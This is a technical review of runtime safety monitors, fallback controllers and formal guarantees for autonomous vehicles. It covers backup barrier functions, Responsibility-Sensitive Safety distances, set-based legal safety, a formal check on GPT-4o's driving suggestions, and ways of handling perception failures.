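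When fallback policies run in sequence, only the last has to keep the machine safe forever, and the first just has to bring it to a state where the last can do that. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an aggressive controller to reach a small safe set and a cautious one that provably keeps the machine there. The rollout checks the aggressive controller each time, so nobody has to prove anything about it in advance. In a simulated drone landing between two walls, the cautious controller alone kept the drone far from its goal. Using both controllers got it much closer, and when the software also tuned the aggressive controller during the flight, the drone landed. If the aggressive controller is a poor choice, the certified region may shrink to the small safe set.

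The work closest to driving is *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020), which divides a whole trip into modes, such as following a lane or stopping at a line. The car moves to the next mode only if it can reach that mode's target region while avoiding other vehicles. If the next mode becomes impossible, for instance because traffic fills the turning lane, the car switches to a backup sequence, which in the tests meant staying in its lane and stopping at the end. Ahn and colleagues proved that the system avoids collisions and eventually reaches its destination, and they tested it on small car-like robots. The modes are part of normal driving, not emergency fallbacks, but they are chained in the same way.

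Checking sequences of two fallback policies multiplies the computing work. Four policies make 12 ordered pairs, and if the switch can happen at any of ten moments, the monitor must run 120 rollouts in each cycle and check each one against every nearby road user.

### The largest possible safe set

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which *some* way of driving, whether or not it is in the library, avoids collision forever. It is the largest invariant set of collision-free states, so the union of a library's recoverable sets lies inside it. Outside the kernel, a collision may be unavoidable. Ahn and colleagues call the corresponding region around another vehicle its capture set, and their car changes mode only if it can stay out of that set.

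For a car driving straight at a wall with no room to steer, full braking is the only policy needed to cover the kernel, because if it can't stop the car in time, nothing can. A gentler fallback covers only part of the kernel. The earlier example car, travelling at 8 m/s, would need 13.1 m to stop instead of 7.7 m if it braked at only 3 m/s². With only this gentler policy, the monitor would intervene for an obstacle 10 m away even though the car could still stop by braking fully.

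Once fallback policies can include steering, any finite set of them leaves gaps between the manoeuvres it covers. A car might be able to escape by moving over one metre while braking lightly, but if its only swerve policy moves it 1.5 m, the monitor will not find that escape. Adding policies shrinks these gaps but does not eliminate them.

Using several fallbacks can enlarge the certified region even when a longer prediction no longer does. Rabiee and Hoagg show this with a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor tries to keep within set limits on its motion. With one fallback, which brought the rod upright, the certified region stopped growing once the prediction was longer than 15 seconds. They then used three fallbacks, each of which brought the rod to rest at a different angle, and cut the prediction to 5 seconds to keep the amount of computation about the same. This gave a larger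 certified region. From one starting position near the bottom, the rod left its permitted range with the single fallback but stayed inside it with the set of three.

Ong and colleagues point out that methods for computing the kernel itself, without a library, require solving partial differential equations and do not scale well. The usual approach divides the possible states into a grid. A simple car model has four variables (two for position, plus speed and heading), so a grid with 100 steps for each has 100 million cells. One pedestrian with a position and a velocity adds four more variables, which raises the number of cells to 10¹⁶.

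A compromise is to compute a better fallback and safe set before the machine sets off. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, observe that the performance of these methods depends strongly on engineers' initial choice of both. They represent the safe set with polynomials and use an optimiser to enlarge it offline while finding a matching fallback. In simulation, this let the nominal controller run longer before the filter corrected it, but the examples had only two and four state variables.

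### How software combines the policies

If the monitor only switches between controllers, combining the policies is simple. It runs a rollout for each policy and records the smallest distance to any road user at any moment. That distance is the policy's margin. The margin of the library is the largest of these numbers:

M = max over policies ( min over times and road users ( distance ) )

The inner minimum ensures that one policy works against everyone, and the outer maximum forms the union. The monitor can leave the planner in control as long as M will still be positive after the next interval.

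Designs that adjust the planner's command continuously, such as the backup control barrier function, also need a measure of how the margin changes with the command. This is a problem because the maximum margin across several policies has a kink wherever the best policy switches. Researchers have demonstrated several ways around this on pendulums, drones and spacecraft, so the evidence that they would work for a car's fallbacks is still indirect.

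**Soft maximum and minimum.** Rabiee and Hoagg replace the maximum and the minimum with smooth approximations. For margins m₁ to mₙ, the soft maximum is

(1/ρ) ln(e^(ρm₁) + … + e^(ρmₙ)) − (ln n)/ρ

where the designer chooses ρ. It never exceeds the true maximum, so the error is always on the cautious side. If braking leaves a margin of 0.7 m, swerving leaves 0.5 m and ρ is 10 per metre, the formula gives 0.64 m, which means that smoothing has cost 6 cm. A larger ρ reduces this loss but makes the command change more sharply near the kink. Rabiee and Hoagg also simulated a wheeled robot among obstacles, but it had only one fallback, which was to stop.

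Singletary and colleagues' drone controller saves computing time by testing only one manoeuvre per time step. It tries the next one on its list only when the current manoeuvre is no longer available and the basic fallback, which stops the drone, is already running. A small onboard microcontroller repeated the calculation 100 times a second. In one test, two drones flew towards each other and passed safely, with one moving aside while the other carried on. Each drone had to know the other's position and current reserve manoeuvre. Cars could in principle exchange this information, but pedestrians do not broadcast it.

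**SafeSpace**, by Ong and colleagues, is meant to avoid both the kink and the loss from smoothing. Each policy has a condition limiting how fast its margin may shrink. To stay in the union, the machine only has to meet the condition of the policy with the largest margin, so the optimiser may relax the others. In each cycle, it chooses how much to relax them together with the command. The command then changes smoothly, without an explicit switch between policies.

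Wherever several safe sets overlap, this smoothness requires a single command to satisfy the conditions of all of them. Such a command plausibly exists for the satellite in the first simulation, which had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction and had five safe orientations to fall back on. With all five, the satellite could follow a path along the edge of the permitted region, which it could not do with one. In the second simulation, a spacecraft with very weak thrusters orbited an asteroid, and it followed its intended path more closely with four fallback orbits than with one.

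A car facing an obstacle might not meet the requirement. At the last moment when it can still swerve either way, one condition requires full left steering and the other full right, so no single command satisfies both. The union of the two safe sets is still invariant there, but the car has to pick a side abruptly.

**Set expansion with memory.** Uzun and Daş use a single fallback and enlarge the certified region while the machine is moving. As their software simulates the fallback, it stores small regions along the path and checks that each leads to the next, with the last one inside the original safe set. A later simulation only has to reach one of the stored regions, because the route from there to the safe set is already certified.

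In one simulation, a drone descended into a narrow slot, with a fallback that climbed back to hover at a height of 12 m. When the standard method predicted 5 seconds ahead, it stopped the drone at 8.6 m, because from any lower point the drone could not return to the hover within those 5 seconds. With a 7.5-second prediction the drone stopped at 5.0 m, and with 10 seconds it reached its goal inside the slot, at a height of 0 m. The version with memory reached the goal with a prediction of only 5 seconds. By then it had stored 6,229 regions, which added at most half a millisecond to each step, whereas doubling the prediction length would have added about 1.3 milliseconds to the typical rollout.

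The proof relies on a fixed safe set, and the walls of the slot did not move. On a street, the software would have to discard a stored region as soon as a pedestrian could walk into it.

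## What does a safety guarantee for the switch promise?

Every safety guarantee for a monitored car covers a certain kind of collision and applies only if the car, its sensors and the surrounding road users meet certain conditions. Engineers choose both the conditions and the kind of collision, so two "provably safe" cars can protect people very differently.

### The conditions

Written out in full, a guarantee for the switch has this form. If

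1. the car starts in a state from which a fallback works,
2. sensing errors and delays stay within stated limits, and
3. other road users keep to the behaviour assumptions,

then no collision of the stated kind occurs.

The induction described earlier shows that the first condition holds if the car starts out parked. The limits on sensing and on other people's behaviour have to hold for the whole drive, and the car cannot make other people keep to theirs. If a condition fails, the proof no longer rules out a crash, though the car may still not crash.

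Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee argument. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) compares the assumptions to a contract that each road user must keep and may rely on the others to keep. Some events fall outside any such contract. Hasuo's example is a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly.

Guarantees also differ in how long they last. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of obtaining one. Reachability analysis runs during the drive and computes every state the car could reach, but its guarantee ends at the prediction horizon. With theorem proving, engineers prove safety in advance for unlimited time, and the car only has to run a quick arithmetic check. The proof takes more human effort and usually requires a simpler model of the car. Both methods need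 an accurate model. The monitoring cycle described earlier extends its guarantee beyond the horizon by accepting only plans that end in a safe set. Without that requirement, a car could pass one two-second check after another until it reached a state with no safe plan left.

### Four grades of promise

The table sorts the promises roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Promise | Meaning | What can still happen |
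|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety | The car is never in a collision | Nothing |
| Legal safety | The car never causes a collision as long as others behave lawfully | Collisions in which someone else broke the rules |
| Passive safety | The car is at rest whenever a collision happens | Someone runs into the stopped car |
| Probability bound | Collisions are rarer than a stated rate | Any kind of collision, at up to that rate |

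Passive safety comes from mobile robotics. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, Koschi (2021) considers it a poor fit for roads because the car may stop where others can no longer avoid it. For example, a cyclist at 6 m/s who takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs 6 + 6²/6 = 12 m to stop. A car that pulls across and stops 5 m ahead of the cyclist is passively safe, even though it has caused the crash.

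Passive friendly safety closes this gap. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines it as requiring the machine to also leave others enough room to stop, assuming a minimum for their braking power and a maximum for their reaction time. In the example, the car would have to stop at least 12 m from the cyclist.

The order in the table is rough because a weaker guarantee may rest on weaker assumptions. The proofs of passive safety in that work require very little information about the obstacles. Legal safety allows the assumption that pedestrians stay off the road where the rules prohibit them. If the only assumption is a top walking speed, the car must be stopped by the time anyone reaches it, even someone crossing illegally.

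A bound on the probability of an accident also covers crashes caused by people who break the rules, such as drunk drivers, because every crash counts towards the accident rate. But it is hard to show that the probability is low enough. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. They estimate that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

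A monitor can also work with probabilities directly. The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check may fail with probability δ, adding up the risks gives a bound of one in a billion per hour only if δ is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even a δ of one in a million would allow a failure about every 28 hours.

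*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for learned components. It proposes aiming for statistical guarantees instead, which engineers would establish for each component and then extend to the whole system.

### Why absolute safety is out of reach

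An inevitable collision state is one from which the car will eventually collide whatever it does. These states lie outside the viability kernel, and computing all of them while driving takes too long. Mehdipour and colleagues report that software can instead test the present situation by computing every collision-free state the car can still reach. If that set becomes empty, a collision is unavoidable, and the car can only try to make the impact less severe.

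Whether a collision is inevitable from a given state depends on what other road users might do. Suppose the autonomous car can assume only that other vehicles obey the laws of physics. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car at 14 m/s could move 2 m sideways into the autonomous car's lane in about one second. The autonomous car, travelling at the same speed, needs 2.6 s to stop, and the other driver could still hit it after it stopped. Under this assumption, passing any oncoming vehicle is unsafe.

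Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by vehicles, which has nowhere to go if they close in. They note that the car could rule this out only by "staying in the parking lot". A useful guarantee therefore cannot cover everything that other vehicles could physically do, and researchers disagree about how to choose what to exclude.

### The safe distance in RSS

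Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into five rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver should also take care where the view is limited and avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another. Each rule then needs a mathematical form for each type of situation, including encounters with pedestrians.

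The best-known part covers one car following another in the same lane. The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

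Hasuo cites example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². For two cars at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), they give:

| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car responds | 14 × 0.3 | 4.20 m |
| Extra distance if it accelerates meanwhile | ½ × 2 × 0.3² | 0.09 m |
| Rear car brakes from 14.6 m/s | 14.6² / 8 | 26.65 m |
| Front car brakes | 14² / 16 | −12.25 m |
| Safe gap | | 18.7 m |

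The first of the proof's two parts shows that the formula is right for a single emergency. In the worst case, the front car brakes at B from the start while the rear car accelerates at a for the full response time and then brakes at only b. Since b is smaller than B, once the rear car is as fast as the front car, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the two could collide before stopping even if their stopping points were clear of each other, so the formula would not be enough.

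The second part extends this to a whole drive by induction:

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap is safe there can be no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car makes what RSS calls the proper response: it accelerates at no more than a for up to ρ seconds, then brakes at b or harder. By the first part of the proof, it does not hit the front car.
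4. This continues until the gap is safe again, which leads back to step 2, or until the car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap, which leads back to step 1.

For this rule, the monitor only has to compare the measured gap with d. It needs no rollout because the proof already covers what happens next. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) maps the rule directly onto the Simplex design. The fallback is the proper response, the monitor switches to it when the gap is too short, and the planner regains control once the gap exceeds d by some margin.

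The rule also avoids conflicts between road users that each require a different escape. The car calculates an acceleration limit for each vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one. This works because the limits can only require the car to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that it would fail if the rules also required a driver to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because the car might then have to brake and accelerate at once.

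### Sound assumptions and usable gaps

The safe gap depends heavily on the chosen values. The table shows the gap for the cars at 14 m/s when one value is changed at a time. The last column gives the number of cars one lane could carry per hour if each were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the safe gap.

| Assumption | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 18.7 m | 2,170 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 21.1 m | 1,970 |
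| Front car may stop instantly | 30.9 m | 1,420 |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | 34.8 m | 1,280 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 9.8 m | 3,520 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A higher value for the front car's braking makes the assumption more likely to be true, but it lengthens the gap, and in packed traffic other drivers will move into a long gap. A lower value keeps traffic moving, but the proof then doesn't cover some real emergencies. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car has kept only 18.7 m, the rear car could hit it at about 4.4 m/s. The rear car would probably brake harder than 4 m/s² and avoid the crash, but the guarantee doesn't cover this. The guarantee also doesn't cover a front car that hits a lorry and stops in a metre or two.

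A rear car can follow more closely if it is guaranteed to brake harder, but its stops will be harsher for its passengers and for whoever is behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set values such as this guaranteed braking rate, because these values determine what one driver may expect of another.

IEEE 2846, published in 2022, takes a step in this direction. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how fast they might travel, how hard they might accelerate or brake, how quickly they might change direction and how long they might take to respond. Hasuo cites it as a notable example of efforts to bring RSS into regulation. But the standard does not set values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers can comply with it and still keep gaps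 as different as those in the table.

### Legal safety as a set of allowed movements

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich starts from traffic law instead. Mehdipour and colleagues trace the term "legal safety" to a 2013 study of motorway driving by Vanholme and others. A 2020 article by Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, included in Koschi's thesis, extends the idea to city streets. They count any physically possible movement as lawful if it breaks none of the traffic rules they list from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

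In each cycle, their software carries out four steps:

1. It computes every position that each road user could physically occupy over the next few seconds, allowing for measurement errors.
2. It removes positions that a road user could reach only by breaking a rule. Vehicles may not reverse, leave the road, change into an oncoming lane, or follow or cut in too closely. They may exceed the speed limit only by a set factor.
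3. It computes where the car itself could go without touching any of the remaining positions.
4. It searches this area for a fail-safe trajectory that ends at a standstill somewhere the car may stop.

Because the software starts with everything that is physically possible, an incomplete list of rules does not weaken the guarantee. A missing rule makes the predicted area too large, so the car is more cautious than it needs to be. If a road user breaks a rule, the software can relax that rule in later predictions. But the plan the car is already following was checked only against the behaviour that seemed possible before the rule was broken.

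Pek and his co-authors tested this on traffic they had recorded from a BMW. In one scenario, the car had to turn left across an oncoming vehicle and a cycle lane. They tried three planners, one of which ignored all other road users, to imitate a learned planner that could not yet avoid collisions. With all three, the monitor stopped the car before the junction and let it turn once the cyclist had passed. With the planner that ignored everyone, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² but stood still for less than two seconds. The computation took 177 milliseconds on average. The recorded road users could not react to the car, so the test gives little evidence about how real drivers would respond to such braking.

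### What the two camps disagree about

Pek and his co-authors object that RSS cannot rule out accidents that the car itself causes, because others may not behave as the common-sense rules lead it to expect. For example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the car behind, which has allowed for only 8 m/s², hits it. The car behind is at fault because emergency braking is lawful.

The objection is fair for RSS with a low braking value, but it applies less to the method itself. Set-based prediction also needs a limit on acceleration, which Althoff's group sets close to what tyres can physically do. One of their later systems uses 12 m/s². Using that figure in the RSS formula would lengthen the gap from 18.7 m to 22.8 m and cover the same emergency. Neither method protects the car from a driver who breaks the rules outright.

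*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) treats RSS and the set-based method as versions of one promise, that the car will not cause a collision within the next second or two. A more lasting difference is how they handle new situations. RSS needs a separate rule and proof for each kind of encounter, whereas the set-based method runs the same computation on any road layout but needs much more computing per cycle.

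Critics have also questioned how precisely RSS is specified. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) argues informally that the policy, as then written, did not prevent every accident even if all cars followed it, and adds that any fix would need a formal proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects more generally that RSS consists of equations of motion and its rules have no logical form, so nobody can derive their consequences or check them for contradictions.

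In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) wrote the Responsibility Sensitive Safety rules in signal temporal logic, so that a program can check whether a recorded drive follows them. This logic expresses conditions on quantities that change over time, such as "whenever the gap is too short, the car brakes until it is safe". Violations were infrequent in the traffic recordings they selected, which suggests that, with their parameter values, the required gaps were close to those drivers already kept.

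*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) goes further, formally proving the distance rules for driving along a lane in both directions. The proofs do not carry over easily to sideways movement, because a car can drift left and then right without stopping, whereas it must stop before it can reverse. The paper leaves sideways movement to future research, which is a large omission for vehicles packed closely in parallel lanes.

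*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the proofs to intersections. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024) uses the RSS distance to define the dangerous situations in an international standard for testing automated vehicles. RSS therefore now has a formal specification for following another vehicle and for some crossing situations, but not for everything its five rules cover.

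### A language model under a legal-safety check

Althoff's group has also used its method to supervise a large language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) converts the traffic scene into text and prompts the model for three driving actions in order of preference. Each action combines a change of speed with a choice of lane. It then translates the actions into temporal logic and, for each in turn, computes the set of states the car could reach while carrying out the action without a collision. It accepts the first action whose set never becomes empty. If none qualifies, or the model responds too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

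In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had told it to drive faster. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane, then moving there at constant speed. The check rejected both because a vehicle ahead would have left the car nowhere to go. It accepted the third suggestion, to slow down and stay in lane. When the researchers also required compliance with German traffic rules, the check rejected this action too, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car then made a fail-safe stop.

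If the reachable set is empty, no safe version of the action exists, but a nonempty set does not quite prove that one does, because the software deliberately overestimates what the car can reach. The lasting guarantee comes from the fail-safe trajectory, which the software computes in parallel.

The researchers then compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, on a simulated motorway. In some runs, SanDRA assumed that each of the other vehicles would hold its speed, which was taken to be the most likely behaviour, and in others that it might do anything in the set-based prediction. The table gives the results for four lanes of closely spaced vehicles.

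| Planner and check | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 16 of 30 | 94.8 m | none |
| SanDRA, most likely behaviour | 22 of 30 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, most likely behaviour, with traffic rules | 29 of 30 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 30 of 30 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, with traffic rules | 30 of 30 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

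Without the traffic rules, broadening the assumption about other vehicles eliminated all eight collisions, and the car covered only about 5% less distance. Adding the traffic rules interfered much more with driving, as the car then spent about a quarter of its time in fail-safe mode, which here meant hard braking. This is partly due to the test, because most runs began with the car closer to the vehicle ahead than the rules allow, so it had to brake.

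In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues use "legal safety" more broadly than the 2020 article does, to mean that the car never causes any breach of traffic rules, whether or not there is a collision. They maintain that a car can fully control its compliance unless others break the rules first.

Each run lasted only six seconds, and the simulated drivers followed a standard car-following model, so the tests did not show what happens when someone breaks the behaviour assumptions. The check took 0.03 s on average. GPT-4o took 5.6 s to answer, during which a car at 8 m/s travels about 44 m. Testing all 12 possible actions without a language model was also faster than waiting for GPT-4o's reply.

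## What happens to the guarantee when the monitor misperceives the scene?

The guarantees described so far hold only if sensing errors stay within stated limits. If a pedestrian's measured position may be wrong by half a metre, the monitor can keep an extra half metre clear. But if the software never detects the pedestrian, the monitor has no position to measure that distance from.

### A proof about motion covers only detected objects

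The monitor checks the car's plan only against the road users on its list. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the plan can pass the check while the car drives straight at them. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the road users on the list.

In the earlier example, the monitor stopped the car short of a parked truck because it had detected the truck, which the planner had missed. If the monitor had taken its list of objects from the planner's perception, it would have accepted every plan to hold speed, and the car would have hit the truck at 8 m/s.

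Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, list four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. (These failures were not necessarily what caused the crashes.)

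### Shared perception as a common cause of failure

A single fault that disables two components at once is a common cause of failure. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain this problem using the idea of a trusted base, the part of a system that must work for the whole to be safe. The Simplex design takes the planner out of the trusted base but leaves perception in it. Engineers cannot fully verify perception either, partly because nobody can specify exactly which sensor readings indicate a pedestrian.

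Researchers still build monitors that share the planner's perception. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a learned monitor that predicts safety failures using obstacle positions, headings and speeds from the driving system's own perception module.

Adding sensors alone does not solve the problem. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that fusing camera, radar and lidar into one channel provides redundancy but not independence, and recommends separate channels that can each keep the car driving safely.

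Independence matters a great deal. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each detector misses with probability p = 0.001 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both miss about one time in 1,670, so the second detector prevents only 40% of the first one's misses. The correlation comes from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), which found a value close to 0.6 even for networks trained separately, with different data and architectures. Those networks classified small images from academic datasets, so the correlation for pedestrian detectors could be quite different.

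Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption that camera and lidar errors are independent. Bad weather affects both sensors, but the researchers argue that cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, for example because of reflections from particles in the air. Gottschalk and colleagues found that using different simulated sensors reduced the correlation between errors, but not enough to make the errors independent. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies where camera and lidar detectors disagree, object by object, but this comparison can't reveal a pedestrian whom both miss.

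### A simple monitor with its own sensing

Perception Simplex, the predecessor of the Synergistic Simplex design described earlier, gives the monitor its own obstacle detector. The detector uses lidar and geometry instead of a neural network, and it does not classify what it finds, because a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it.

The detector works through each vertical column of lidar points from the bottom up. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is nearly level, but it turns sharply upwards where the beams meet an obstacle. If the angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the software treats the point as part of an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues used this rule and the beam angles to derive the minimum height at which the detector is certain to find an obstacle at a given distance. The monitor brakes if the detector finds an obstacle that the planner has missed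 and that the car might hit before it could stop.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the detector's output. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss, because 153 had inaccurate labels and in the other 10 cases the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

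The guarantee holds only below a certain speed. In a simulation with braking at 7.5 m/s² and obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, the limit was 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h), which corresponds to a guaranteed detection range of about 21 m. Below that speed, the car avoided a collision whenever braking from the start of the run would have avoided one.

The proof covers stationary obstacles, or ones moving away, in clear air. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. By their formula, a sensor with a clear-air range of 100 m would then support a speed of only about 12 m/s in haze and under 4 m/s in dense fog. Even in clear air, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian walking into the car's path, and it doesn't limit how often the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there.

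### Why MIT researchers think a simple monitor is not enough

Jackson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, argue that a monitor needs three properties and that a conventional design can have only two of them:

- Verifiable: it is simple enough for engineers to prove it correct.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when the planner's action is dangerous.
- Sensitive: it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

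Falling snow can cause a lidar-based monitor to misperceive the scene. If a simple monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the lidar points come from something close, it can miss a motorcycle that fills less of the view. With a lower threshold, snowflakes can stop the car on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve this, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

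Conventional emergency braking is simple but often acts too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that applies RSS using the car's full perception can be tolerant and sensitive, but engineers probably can't verify it.

The MIT argument is informal, and Perception Simplex is the best reply to it. Perception Simplex shows that a verifiable monitor can reliably find obstacles if engineers restrict the conditions. But those conditions exclude snow, and tolerance remains unproven, so the paper narrows the MIT claim without refuting it.

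### Certified control: the planner has to supply evidence

Jackson and colleagues' own solution, certified control, relies on an answer often being much easier to check than to find. The planner sends the monitor a certificate, which contains the proposed action and sensor readings that show it is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the planner can choose which to include but cannot invent any.

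In their main example, the planner proposes to continue ahead and selects lidar points as evidence. A beam that returns from 30 m away shows that nothing blocked it over those 30 m. The monitor makes three checks:

1. Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
2. The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
3. No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

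If a certificate passes, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

Suppose the car needs 7.7 m to stop, the largest permitted gap in the evidence is 0.3 m, and a pedestrian half a metre wide stands 6 m ahead. If the planner includes the points on the pedestrian, the distance check fails. If it misclassifies the pedestrian as snow and leaves the points out, the evidence has a gap half a metre wide and the gap check fails. The monitor, which has no pedestrian detector, rejects the certificate in both cases. Removing real snowflakes leaves only small gaps, so the planner can filter them out with unverified software.

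The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller that filtered the snow. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and checked the geometric argument with an automated solver for up to 100 points. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates in the confetti when the way was clear and rejected them when the planner wrongly filtered out the cables.

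A tall, thin pole can fit through the permitted gaps, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The certificate also covers only the lane ahead at that moment, so the guarantee still relies on assumptions about how a pedestrian at the kerb or hidden behind a van will behave.

Certified control also needs a planner that can produce evidence that its actions are safe. A network that maps pixels directly to steering doesn't produce this evidence. If a bug prevents the planner from assembling a certificate, the monitor intervenes even when the action is safe. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

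### Fallback-safe model predictive control

Another approach is to prepare a fallback that works without perception, since perception will sometimes fail. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which software plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and replans.

They first look for a recovery set, which is a safe set in which a simple policy can keep the machine without the failed perception. For a drone, this could be standing on the ground in an empty field, where it no longer needs to detect obstacles. In each cycle, the software then does the following:

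1. It estimates the machine's state, assuming that the perception error is within a chosen limit.
2. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The fallback plan has to reach the recovery set for every error within the limit, using only measurements that remain reliable when perception fails.
3. It carries out the shared first command.
4. If an alarm then signals that perception has failed, the machine follows the rest of the fallback plan, which the software made before the alarm.

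In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. It slowed down before the road until it had a fallback plan for landing on the far side. Another version, which looked for a fallback only after perception had failed, crash-landed on the road.

A car is harder to protect in this way. An aircraft stopped on an empty runway is safe without perception, but a car stopped in traffic relies on the drivers behind it to avoid hitting it. Pulling over without working perception is more dangerous than stopping. The Cruise car mentioned earlier had misclassified its collision before it moved towards the kerb.

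*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AESOP, a later system that keeps fallback plans available while a slower AI model chooses among them. AESOP reached the recovery region in every test scenario.

### Calibrating the alarm

Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if the alarm sounds no later than the first perception fault, meaning the first error beyond the chosen limit. The alarm uses an anomaly score, which rises when the sensor data looks unlike the training data. The score is only a rough guide, so engineers calibrate it:

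1. They record runs in conditions like those of deployment, with accurate measurements of the true state.
2. For each run with a perception fault, they note the anomaly score at the moment the fault first occurs.
3. They set the alarm threshold so that a new fault would rank among the lowest of these scores only rarely.

Suppose there are 99 recorded faults and a new one occurs under the same conditions. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the alarm ignores only the lowest five places, it misses the new fault 5% of the time. That rate holds even if the score is poor, although a poor score will cause many false alarms.

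Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. Sinha and colleagues' bound is

P(missed alarm, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of recorded faults, and TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between calibration and deployment. With δ = 5% and n = 99, the bound is 6% if conditions are the same in both and 26% if TV is 0.2.

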